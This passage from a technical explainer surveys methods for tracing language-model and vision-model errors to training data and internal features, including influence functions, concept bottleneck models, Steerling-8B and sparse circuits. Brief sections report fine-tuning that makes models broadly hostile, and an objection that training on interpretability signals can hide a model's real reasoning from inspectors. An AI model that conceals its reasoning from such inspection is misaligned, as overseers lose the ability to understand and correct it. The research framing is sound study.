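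Facts were much harder to trace. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Removing the sentences that mentioned both parts, and many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy on the facts Wikipedia covered well from 20.5% to 17.3%. Models can therefore get many facts right without the text that states them, perhaps by guessing common answers or using related facts.

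These models were small, and influence may work differently in larger ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that influence scores can reflect both similar wording and internal processes that two examples share, such as step-by-step reasoning in logic problems. But a high score is only an estimate of influence. A stronger test is to remove a group of suspected examples, retrain, and compare the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

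### Which part of a training image misled the model

An influential training image may contain several objects, and the score doesn't show which one mattered. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) developed a method to identify the region that mattered. They first compare the gradients of the misclassified image and each training image, as GradSim does. A strongly negative score means training on that image would make the error worse. They then calculate how much the score would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, and average the results over 50 noisy copies to get a clearer map.

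They fine-tuned an image classifier on photographs of 20 kinds of object, and it mistook a sheep for a dog. The two training images that hurt this prediction most were one of a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep, and one of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map highlighted the dog. This suggests the model had learned to associate features of the sheep with dogs, although retraining without the two images would be a better test.

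In a second experiment, Bacha and George created a known cause of errors by adding a red square to the training images of sheep, but not to those of cows. The model learned to use the square to recognise sheep, and often classified sheep without it as cows. Grad-CAM, a popular tool that highlights the important parts of the image being classified, mostly highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the square, because the test image didn't have one. The new method found the training images with the square and highlighted the square in them.

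To test the maps more generally, they took 1,000 pairs of test and training images, hid all but the most influential pixels of each training image, and trained the model for one more step on the masked image. With 20% of the pixels visible, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when the visible 20% were chosen at random. The maps beat random selection when 10% to 60% of the pixels were visible, and the difference was no longer statistically significant at 70%. This is good evidence that the highlighted pixels matter for one training step, but it doesn't show how the model would differ if it had never been trained on them.

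Bacha and George also tried full influence functions but found the results less satisfactory. One known problem is that the highest scores often go to mislabeled or unusual images, which then appear as explanations for many different predictions.

### Tracing a behaviour instead of a single answer

Sometimes the anomaly is a general behaviour, such as a chatbot becoming hostile, and any one answer that shows it also contains irrelevant details. To address this, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient of the loss on a particular answer in the influence formula with the gradient of v · a(x′). Here a(x′) is the activity in one layer of the model, and v is a direction in that activity corresponding to a concept such as "evil". The method then estimates which training examples strengthened the concept.

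When asked about revenge, one fine-tuned model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions identified training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking as influential. Concept Influence identified examples about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, which seem much more closely related to the hostile behaviour.

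Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless examples, and the other half was extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or maths solutions with mistakes. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the score more effectively than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% could make the model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. This is direct evidence that the selected examples, as a group, caused the behaviour.

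Vector Filter, a much simpler method, measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, which also needs a compute-intensive Hessian calculation beforehand. But Vector Filter measures only how closely an example resembles the concept, and it sometimes failed completely on the maths dataset, where the harmful examples were wrong solutions that did not look evil.

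The simpler method did best on a real collection of chatbot conversations, about 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training on all of them raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Resemblance may therefore be enough to identify harmful training data when the data looks like the behaviour it causes.

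### PRISM and its prototypes

Ley and Adebayo (2025), in *PRISM*, built the link to training data into the model itself. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, z, and multiplies it by a matrix W to score every possible next token. PRISM rewrites z as a weighted sum of a few prototypes, which are learned patterns that each represent a cluster of similar training text, plus a residual r for whatever they miss:

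z = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ + r

scores = α₁Wp₁ + α₂Wp₂ + … + αₖWpₖ + Wr

The weight α of each prototype depends on the prototype's similarity to z. PRISM keeps only the most similar prototypes and never uses negative weights. Training pulls each prototype towards training text, pulls the text towards the prototypes, and keeps the residual small. Afterwards, a single pass through the data finds the passages closest to each prototype. When the model produces a strange word, the investigator can read off each prototype's contribution and look up its passages without calculating gradients or a Hessian.

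The largest version has 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, which add 1.7% to its size. It averaged 44.7% on a set of standard tests, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary model of the same design, and its loss was about 4% higher. More than half of its prototypes represent word forms and grammar, so its explanations may often be of little help in finding where the content of an answer came from.

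The contributions add up exactly to the score whether or not the prototypes are the right explanation, because the residual r is defined as whatever the prototypes leave over. We could replace every prototype with an arbitrary pattern, recalculate r, and get the same predictions. The size of r therefore matters, and a strange word that comes mostly from r has no explanation in terms of training text.

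Ley and Adebayo show that strengthening or weakening a prototype changes the text the model produces. This doesn't show that the model learned the prototype from its associated passages, because PRISM chooses those by similarity. If someone deleted the passages and retrained the model, it might learn almost the same prototype from other text. The passages are a good place to start looking for a cause, but testing whether they affected what the model learned requires retraining without them.

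### The Tulu-3 phrase

Investigators can find a cause without influence functions, as in the case of Tulu-3, an open language model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched 10,000 of Tulu-3's fine-tuning examples for odd connections between prompts and responses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a language model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a label, such as "mentions of dogs", so the researchers could tag every text with the concepts it contains.

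The researchers looked for features that occurred together unusually often even though their labels had little in common. Prompts with features for maths, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) tended to have responses with a feature for "hope". The researchers read these examples and found maths answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". They also asked a language model to look for such correlations, but it missed this one.

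A correlation in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned it, so Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts that varied five features of the original ones. Tulu-3 used the phrase especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, even for some programming problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it. These results make the fine-tuning data a very likely cause, although retraining without the examples would be a more direct test.

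The researchers then traced the phrase to the instructions given to another language model, which had generated the maths examples. Those instructions required the phrase as part of the answer format. If Tulu-3's developers didn't want the phrase, the root cause is that requirement, or the failure to remove the words before training. Deleting the examples would fix this model, but the same instructions would put the phrase into the next dataset.

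## Finding the fault in models that reason through named concepts

An investigator can plot the effect of age or blood pressure on a prediction, but a plot for a single pixel of an X-ray would be useless to a doctor because the pixel has no meaning of its own. In a concept bottleneck model, the final prediction depends instead on named concepts, which a doctor can check.

### Two stages and four outcomes

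Take a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. Its first stage grades bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, each from 0 to 3. Its second stage calculates

severity = 0.5 × spurs + 0.8 × narrowing

One X-ray plainly shows grade 2 spurs and grade 3 narrowing, but the model's concept scores are 2 for spurs and 0 for narrowing, and it predicts a severity of only 1.0. The second stage calculated the severity correctly from the wrong narrowing score, so the fault is in the image or the first stage. Changing the narrowing score to 3 raises the severity to 3.4.

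A doctor who can judge both the concepts and the answer can narrow the search like this for any case:

| Concepts | Answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The input, the first stage, or the concept labels it learned from |
| Right | Wrong | The second stage, or something important that isn't among the concepts |
| Wrong | Right | Errors that cancel out, a concept that hardly matters, or a route around the concepts |
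| Right | Right | No fault visible in this case, so the expectation may have been wrong |

When a model gets both the concepts and the answer wrong, the wrong concepts may not have caused the wrong answer. To check, the doctor should correct the concepts and rerun the second stage, which predicts the answer from them. If the answer is still wrong, there is another fault. Wrong concepts behind a right answer are easy to miss because people rarely investigate right answers, but the errors may not cancel out for the next patient.

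### When correcting a concept helps

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. In one experiment, on knee X-rays, they simulated an expert's help by replacing the model's concept scores with radiologists' recorded readings, and the model's severity grades became more accurate.

Corrections work well in such a model because the second stage receives only the concepts, but they can fail when information has another way to reach the answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Shin and colleagues, who found that a correction may not reach the output if few concepts are active or if the model has learned to route information around the concepts.

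Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, compared small language models trained on children's stories with 623 concepts. A model that predicted from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of an ordinary model. Adding an unlabelled side channel closed most of the gap, but changing a concept then had only about a third as much effect on the next word, because the side channel still carried the old information. A third design trained the concept part so that the side channel could not influence it. It kept about twice as much of the effect as the second design and also predicted better.

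Therefore, when correcting a concept does not fix the prediction, the concept may not have caused the error, or it may have caused it while the side channel carried the same mistake.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

Concept leakage happens when a concept's score carries information unrelated to the concept it is named for. If developers train both stages together, training favours any change to a concept's score that improves the answer, even if the change is unrelated to the concept.

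Suppose the first stage gives a probability of bone spurs instead of a grade. On X-rays with clear spurs, it gives about 0.81 for images from one hospital and 0.89 for images from another. A radiologist would accept both values as meaning that spurs are present. But the second stage can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart, and if one of them treats sicker patients, using the difference makes its predictions more accurate.

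Leakage can also make a correction harmful. If a radiologist changes a score from 0.81 to 1, the second stage may treat the patient as coming from the other hospital, even though the concept is now exactly right. One way to look for leakage is to replace the scores with exact zeros and ones in cases whose concepts are already right, and see whether the answers change. Some change is legitimate, since a score of 0.6 may reflect real uncertainty about a blurred image. Large changes on clear images more strongly suggest leakage.

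Koh and colleagues trained the second stage separately on the true concept labels so that it could not learn a hidden signal. The disadvantage is that, in use, the second stage receives the first stage's imperfect estimates, which it was not trained on.

A concept can also have the wrong meaning because its labels were bad. Developers often generate these labels with a model that handles both images and text. Barbiero and colleagues tested three such models on copies of a handwritten digit, each redder than the last. All three often ranked the copies incorrectly by redness, and two could give a different answer when the same two images swapped places.

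They then looked for the fault in Moondream2, which had made the most errors. They used the model's internal representation to match each test image to the most similar of a set of reference images, and ranked the test images by the redness of their matches. The ranking was perfect, so Moondream2 had represented the colour correctly, and the fault lay in how it turned that representation into an answer.

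### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before its output. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 "discovered" ones, which the model learned without labels. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls the model the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

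Steerling generates text by filling in blanks, while most language models write from left to right. During training, Guide Labs replaced random tokens with a mask token, and the model learned to restore the originals. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, which all start as masks.

The named concepts come from Atlas, a system that Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes. A language model tagged 44 million passages with words and phrases, and software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into concepts such as "Investing and Capital Markets". A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion training passages.

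To test whether the concepts made sense, Guide Labs showed people lists of words typical of 100 of them. People found the list recognisable as a concept in 55% of responses and called it incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people also rated possible names without knowing where they came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names suggested by other people averaged 3.50. The names are therefore good on the whole, but an investigator can't assume that any particular one is accurate.

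For each token, the transformer, the large neural network that does most of the work, produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Before the usual matrix W turns h into token scores, Steerling splits it into three parts:

h = (a₁K₁ + a₂K₂ + …) + (b₁U₁ + b₂U₂ + …) + r

Each K is the direction of a named concept, and each U is the direction of a discovered one. The activations a and b lie between 0 and 1 and show how strongly each concept is present. The residual r is whatever remains. If W_y is the row of W for token y, the token's score is

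score(y) = Σ aᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ bⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + r · W_y

Each term is one contribution, and the terms add up exactly to the score. After a later round of training, Guide Labs limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 discovered concepts.

As in PRISM, the sum would be exact even with meaningless concepts. The concepts matter only if training makes them carry the information, and Guide Labs used four losses for this:

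- The language loss penalises wrong guesses for the hidden tokens.
- The concept loss penalises activations that disagree with the Atlas labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the loss uses the probability that at least one token expresses it. If two tokens have activations of 0.5, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to capture what the named ones leave out, which keeps the residual small.
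- The independence loss penalises overlap between the named and discovered parts.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs first fed the true concept labels into the prediction, as Koh and colleagues had done, then gradually replaced them with the model's own estimates. It also randomly dropped the residual during training so that the model could not depend on it.

The discovered concepts get their names afterwards. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), researchers looked at which tokens each concept promotes most. One promotes British spellings and another broken characters. Names chosen this way describe what a concept does to the output, so an investigator who wants to know why it was active should also look at text that activates it. On a measure of coherence, most discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named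 ones.

### The one-stock answer

Guide Labs demonstrates the tools on the question "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" Steerling replies that this is not an easy choice, warns about risk and recommends diversifying. For one passage of the answer, these named concepts contributed most:

| Contribution | Concept |
|---|---|
| 0.028 | Investing and Capital Markets, and Risk and Danger (together) |
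| 0.0094 | Retail Speculative Trading |
| 0.0085 | Small Number Representations |
| 0.0064 | Second-Person Address |

The tool gets these numbers by adding up each concept's contributions to the tokens that Steerling wrote. The ranking seems sensible. "Small Number Representations" probably reflects the "one" in "one stock", and "Second-Person Address" fits an answer that uses "you". But without a total for the passage, the numbers don't show how much of the answer these concepts account for.

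The answer also mistakenly warns that a person with all their money in one stock faces "systemic risk", the danger that the whole financial system will fail. The actual danger is company-specific risk, which diversifying reduces. The concepts look right even though the answer is wrong, because investing and risk are the right topics for this sentence.

Comparing "systemic" and "specific" directly would be more helpful than listing topics, because both words belong to the same topics. The last step is linear, so each named concept adds aᵢKᵢ · (W_systemic − W_specific) to the gap between the two words' scores, assuming each word is a single token. If the named concepts favour both words about equally, the choice must have come from the discovered concepts or the residual.

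A second tool, integrated gradients, estimates how much each word of the question mattered. It moves a token's internal representation step by step from that of the mask token to its real value and adds up the effects on the output score. This requires a starting point that stands for "no information". Most language models have never learned one, but masks appeared throughout Steerling's training. However, the steps in between mix a mask with a word, and such mixtures never occurred in training. If an important conclusion depends on one word, it seems safer to replace that word with a mask and run the model again.

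The third tool searches for training passages that resemble the answer. For the one-stock question, it found three passages with a similarity of 0.96. One is about the risk of missing a good time to enter the market, and another is about investing with borrowed money. To make the search possible, Guide Labs converts Steerling's hidden states into the format of a different model, which had already indexed the 11 billion passages. The matches therefore depend on that model and the conversion as well as on Steerling.

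Guide Labs has become more careful about what such matches mean. Its release announcement said users could trace the training data that "drove the output", but in the August revision of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call the search a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), for example, the passages shown for "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" are about Abraham Lincoln and could hardly have taught the model that fact.

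### Suppressing a concept

If a concept seems responsible for an unwanted output, an investigator can try to suppress it by subtracting its effect from every token's score. This can promote unrelated words, because a concept raises some tokens' scores and lowers others, and subtracting a negative effect increases the score.

Suppose someone wants to suppress a concept about publishing:

| Token | Original score | Effect of the concept | After simple subtraction | After gated subtraction |
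|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | 9 | +8 | 1 | 1 |
| table | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| problem | 2 | −6 | 8 | 2 |

Simple subtraction makes "problem" the most likely word, although it has nothing to do with publishing. When Guide Labs tried this on a real publishing concept, the words it promoted included "problem" and "breakpoints". The company's solution is to subtract only positive effects:

new score = old score − s × max(0, effect)

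where s sets the strength. Steerling also pushes the hidden state away from the concept in earlier layers.

This subtraction controls the output but gives only weak evidence about the cause, because it lowers the scores of publishing words whether or not the publishing concept was active. The words can disappear even if the concept did not contribute to them. A more informative test would remove only the concept's own contribution, aᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y), and hold everything else fixed.

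Guide Labs' most striking result has the same problem. On prompts asking for harmful content, the company reduced the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29% without retraining the model. It combined suppression with a method that copies the concept activations of "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response. Copying a refusal will tend to produce a refusal whatever caused the original answer. The company says it has only begun to test how reliable the approach is.

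Strengthening a concept was difficult at first. Guide Labs found that about a third of the concepts it tested never became active, however strongly it added them. It had not trained the model to respond to such changes, so it added a later training phase to teach this. Madsen and colleagues report that after this training, an AI judge's average score for how clearly the requested concept appeared rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking the earlier model for the concept in the prompt had given 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality.

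### An outside test of corrections

Basu and colleagues tested whether changing concepts could correct Steerling's medical mistakes. They gave Steerling 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an emergency. It flagged 35% of the hazards.

They then tried to correct Steerling's mistakes on 132 hazards that a doctor had written as test cases. Steerling had caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between caught and missed hazards of the same kind, and set them to various levels. The best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, but the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

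The best setting turned off the hazard-related concepts, which is unlikely to help a model notice hazards. This makes it more likely that the changes merely disturbed the output. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since Basu and colleagues specify repeatable text generation for two of their experiments on another model but not for this one.

Steerling is deliberately designed to have few concepts active at a time, so having few active doesn't show that those concepts have little effect. Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute too little for corrections to work, noting that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. The remaining 0.08% amounts to about 27 of the 33,732 named concepts active on average, close to the 32 that Steerling's later design allows.

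A bigger problem is that Steerling could barely do the task. It flagged 30% of the harmless cases and almost the same share of the hazards. Correcting a concept can help only if the rest of the model can use the corrected value. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tasks Steerling can do, but it shows that a test of corrections needs random concepts for comparison, since 17 corrected misses might otherwise have looked like a success.

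Barbiero and colleagues also trained a small model with the same design as Steerling. Changing a concept in this model affected the next word less, on average, than in their other three concept models. However, suppressing a group of related concepts almost eliminated the words associated with that group. The full Steerling model had extra training, which may have made it more responsive to such changes.

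### Costs and scaling

In Guide Labs' own tests, Steerling scored lower on average than other models. Before instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five other models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in their training data and methods.

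A fairer test compared smaller models with and without the concept layer. Guide Labs found that the layer made predictions slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with computing power. The fitted curves predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72 given that Steerling used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest models in the fit. The gap did not grow partly because the layer takes up a much larger share of the smallest models. It makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling.

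Guide Labs also reports that the models became more interpretable as they grew. One of its measures is the share of each score that comes from concepts, which Madsen and colleagues put at 89% for the instruction-trained model. This share includes discovered concepts as well as named ones, and it counts positive and negative contributions alike. If the named concepts add 5 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%, even though their contributions cancel out and the final score of 1 equals the residual.

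Overlap between the two kinds of concept makes such cancellation more likely, and Guide Labs' measure of overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may change more between an answer and the text before it than within an ordinary document, which would make the answer's concepts harder to predict.

### Does training the concepts hide the real reasons?

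The split covers only the last step of the calculation. If "Risk and Danger" is active in an answer about gardening, an investigator can see how much it added to each word, but the reason it became active lies in the transformer, which is as opaque as any other language model's. The input tool can identify words in the prompt that contributed, but not the steps in between. Guide Labs accepts this, saying that its formal conditions for faithfulness apply to particular kinds of explanation and that it doesn't claim people can understand the whole model.

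The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises a more fundamental objection, that training activations to match labelled concepts is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. The model could then look interpretable even though the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. A commenter in *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a discussion of another company's work, argues that such training pushes hidden reasoning into whatever parts of the model people don't understand. In Steerling, those would be the residual and the less coherent discovered concepts.

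Guide Labs' main answer is that the concepts are part of the calculation. If a concept's contribution changes and everything else stays fixed, the score changes by exactly that amount. The company also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when it tried training a model without a residual, performance fell so much that it decided to keep the residual.

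Barbiero and colleagues provide some independent support. They measured how changes in the input affected Steerling's final hidden state, and found that about 500 named concepts accounted for nearly all of the effect, even with the discovered concepts left out. So the claim that the named concepts have no real effect seems too strong. Leakage is harder to rule out, because a concept can have a large effect on the output and still carry information that isn't part of its named meaning.

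## Finding the fault in a neural network's weights and internal features

Steerling-8B's contributions show which concepts affected a word, but not why the transformer activated them, and most language models have no named concepts. To find earlier causes, an investigator has to examine the network's weights or the activity they produce. Researchers have tried three ways to make this possible: training networks with mostly zero weights, splitting a trained network's weights into components, and using sparse autoencoders.

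### Why a single weight rarely has one meaning

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to perform many functions. A likely reason is superposition, in which features share neurons so that the network can represent more features than it has neurons.

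Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent three features of a text:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dates | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect French, the next layer can calculate −0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2, which gives 1 for French and −0.5 for code or dates. If the network then replaces negative numbers with zero, as many do, the detector works perfectly whenever only one feature is present. But neither weight is specific to French, because both neurons also respond to other things.

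The effective weight of −0.5 from code to the French detector is an interference weight, a by-product of representing three features with only two neurons. Someone who traced this path might wrongly conclude that the model treats code as evidence against French. The weight usually has no effect, but in a program with French comments it lowers the detector's output from 1 to 0.5, which might be enough to cause a strange prediction. An interference weight can therefore be the fault even though it doesn't represent anything the model learned about French.

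### Networks with almost all weights at zero

One way to discourage such sharing is to give each neuron very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI language models this way on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

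They then looked for circuits, the small parts of a model that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they extracted a circuit as follows:

1. They gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which the layers pass information.
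2. They fixed each switched-off node at its average value over the training data.
3. An optimiser adjusted the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes still on.
4. They took the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction error. The model could still do the task when the researchers kept only a circuit, and its performance fell sharply when they removed only the circuit.

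The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, then brings this information to the end of the string. If the model closed a string with the wrong mark, an investigator could check these steps one at a time.

### A failure predicted from a circuit

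A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Opening brackets activate a few channels, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. The model uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above it.

An average is a poor way to count. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15:

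| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the model. The long-list error also occurred in dense models of similar ability. If a user reported only that the model left one long list unclosed, an analyst could use the circuit to explain the error and identify which other lists were at risk, which is close to what a root-cause analysis should deliver.

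The explanation took about a day of a researcher's time and is incomplete. The six channels in the simplified account have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers left out 11 more attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. They say it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

### When pruning builds a circuit instead of finding one

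In February 2026, a researcher repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked easy to understand. But the same pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task.

The sensible version of the task was to continue a phrase such as "when Leo went home" with "he" or "she", depending on the name. The nonsense version was to continue it with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this from stories, but a circuit of about 30 nodes chose the correct word more than 95% of the time. The sensible task needed about 10 nodes.

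Switching off a node changes the calculation, so an optimiser choosing among thousands of nodes can find a combination whose side effects happen to give the desired answer. The circuits for real tasks showed signs of this too. In one model, an attention head took information mainly from the name before pruning but averaged over every token afterwards. This worked only because the remaining nodes barely responded to anything except names. Another node responded to male names before pruning and to female names afterwards.

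A circuit found by pruning can make the wrong prediction about a new case. One task used prompts like "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", where the right continuation is "her". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by finding the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have used the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that used the second name, and these circuits were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender.

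The replication set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This made the circuits much smaller and perhaps less faithful, so OpenAI's circuits may be better than the replication's. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training sparse models. Errors predicted from OpenAI's bracket circuit also occurred in the complete model, which supports the circuit more strongly than its small size does.

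Removing weights from a finished model doesn't seem to have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a trained vision transformer generally made its circuits larger. Gao and colleagues suggest a different way to study an existing model. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into the other's format. When they replaced the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark with its signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

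### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could cover a weight's role across all kinds of text. They removed one weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave the passages containing them to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess about when the weight matters.

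To score a guess, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the program indicated it mattered. Suppose the guess is that a weight matters only after the word "import", and removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. Restoring it only after "import" cuts the increase to 0.001, so the guess recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 0.0095, so the rest of the text accounts for only 5%. The guess therefore describes the weight well. To pass, a guess had to recover at least 75% of the effect and apply to at most half of all tokens, and the rest of the text could account for no more than 25% of the effect.

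They tested OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a successful description:

| Model | On the text used to write it | On new text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Replication, sparse | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
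| Pythia-70m, dense | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

The abstract's figure for the sparse models is 12% to 31%, but the strictest test gives 9.6% to 15%, which is still far more than in the dense models. Weights with larger effects were also easier to describe, which helps because an investigator is more likely to be interested in those weights.

One neuron in OpenAI's model appeared to detect numbers. Of its nine incoming weights, some mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. If the model handled only three-digit numbers badly, an investigator could start with the weights for those. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most are also based on only one or two neighbouring tokens, so they could not describe a weight whose importance depends on the meaning of a sentence.

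### Splitting the weights of an existing network

Sparse training requires a new model, but the anomaly has usually occurred in a model that already exists. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed adversarial parameter decomposition, a method for splitting the weights of a trained network. The work comes mainly from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

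It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one components:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each component measures how strongly one pattern, v, is present in the incoming activity and adds another pattern, u, to the output in proportion. Δ is the remainder that the components don't account for, and training keeps it small.

As with the splits in earlier sections, an exact sum isn't enough to make the pieces meaningful. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

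y₁ = 3x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂

We could use one component for each input, or we could use one that reads x₁ + x₂ and adds twice that amount to both outputs, and another that reads x₁ − x₂, adds it to y₁ and subtracts it from y₂. Both versions reproduce the layer exactly. But if the two inputs are usually equal, the second version is simpler, because x₁ − x₂ is usually zero and only the component that reads x₁ + x₂ is active. The method looks for splits in which each token needs as few components as possible.

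To decide which components a token needs, a separate network gives each one a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 has to stay. One with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output. During training, the researchers replace W with

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each m can take any value from that component's g up to 1. The leftover Δ also gets a multiplier, with an importance fixed at 0. Training penalises any change in the model's output. It also penalises high importance values and components that many tokens need.

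The researchers choose some of the multipliers at random and set others adversarially, using an optimiser to do as much damage as possible. Suppose component A raises a token's score by 5 and component B lowers it by 5. Removing both has no effect, so a simple test would classify both as unimportant. If the optimiser keeps A and removes B, however, the score rises by 5. Testing only one combination of removals lets errors cancel out, which may be how pruning finds circuits for nonsense tasks.

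### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and neuron-layer matrices into about 39,000 components, of which only about 10,000 were ever noticeably important. The model used an average of 205 important components per token.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all components included and Δ left out, the loss was 2.72. With only the important components, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had already reached a loss in that range after 8% to 12% of its training, so the important components leave out a good deal of what the model does.

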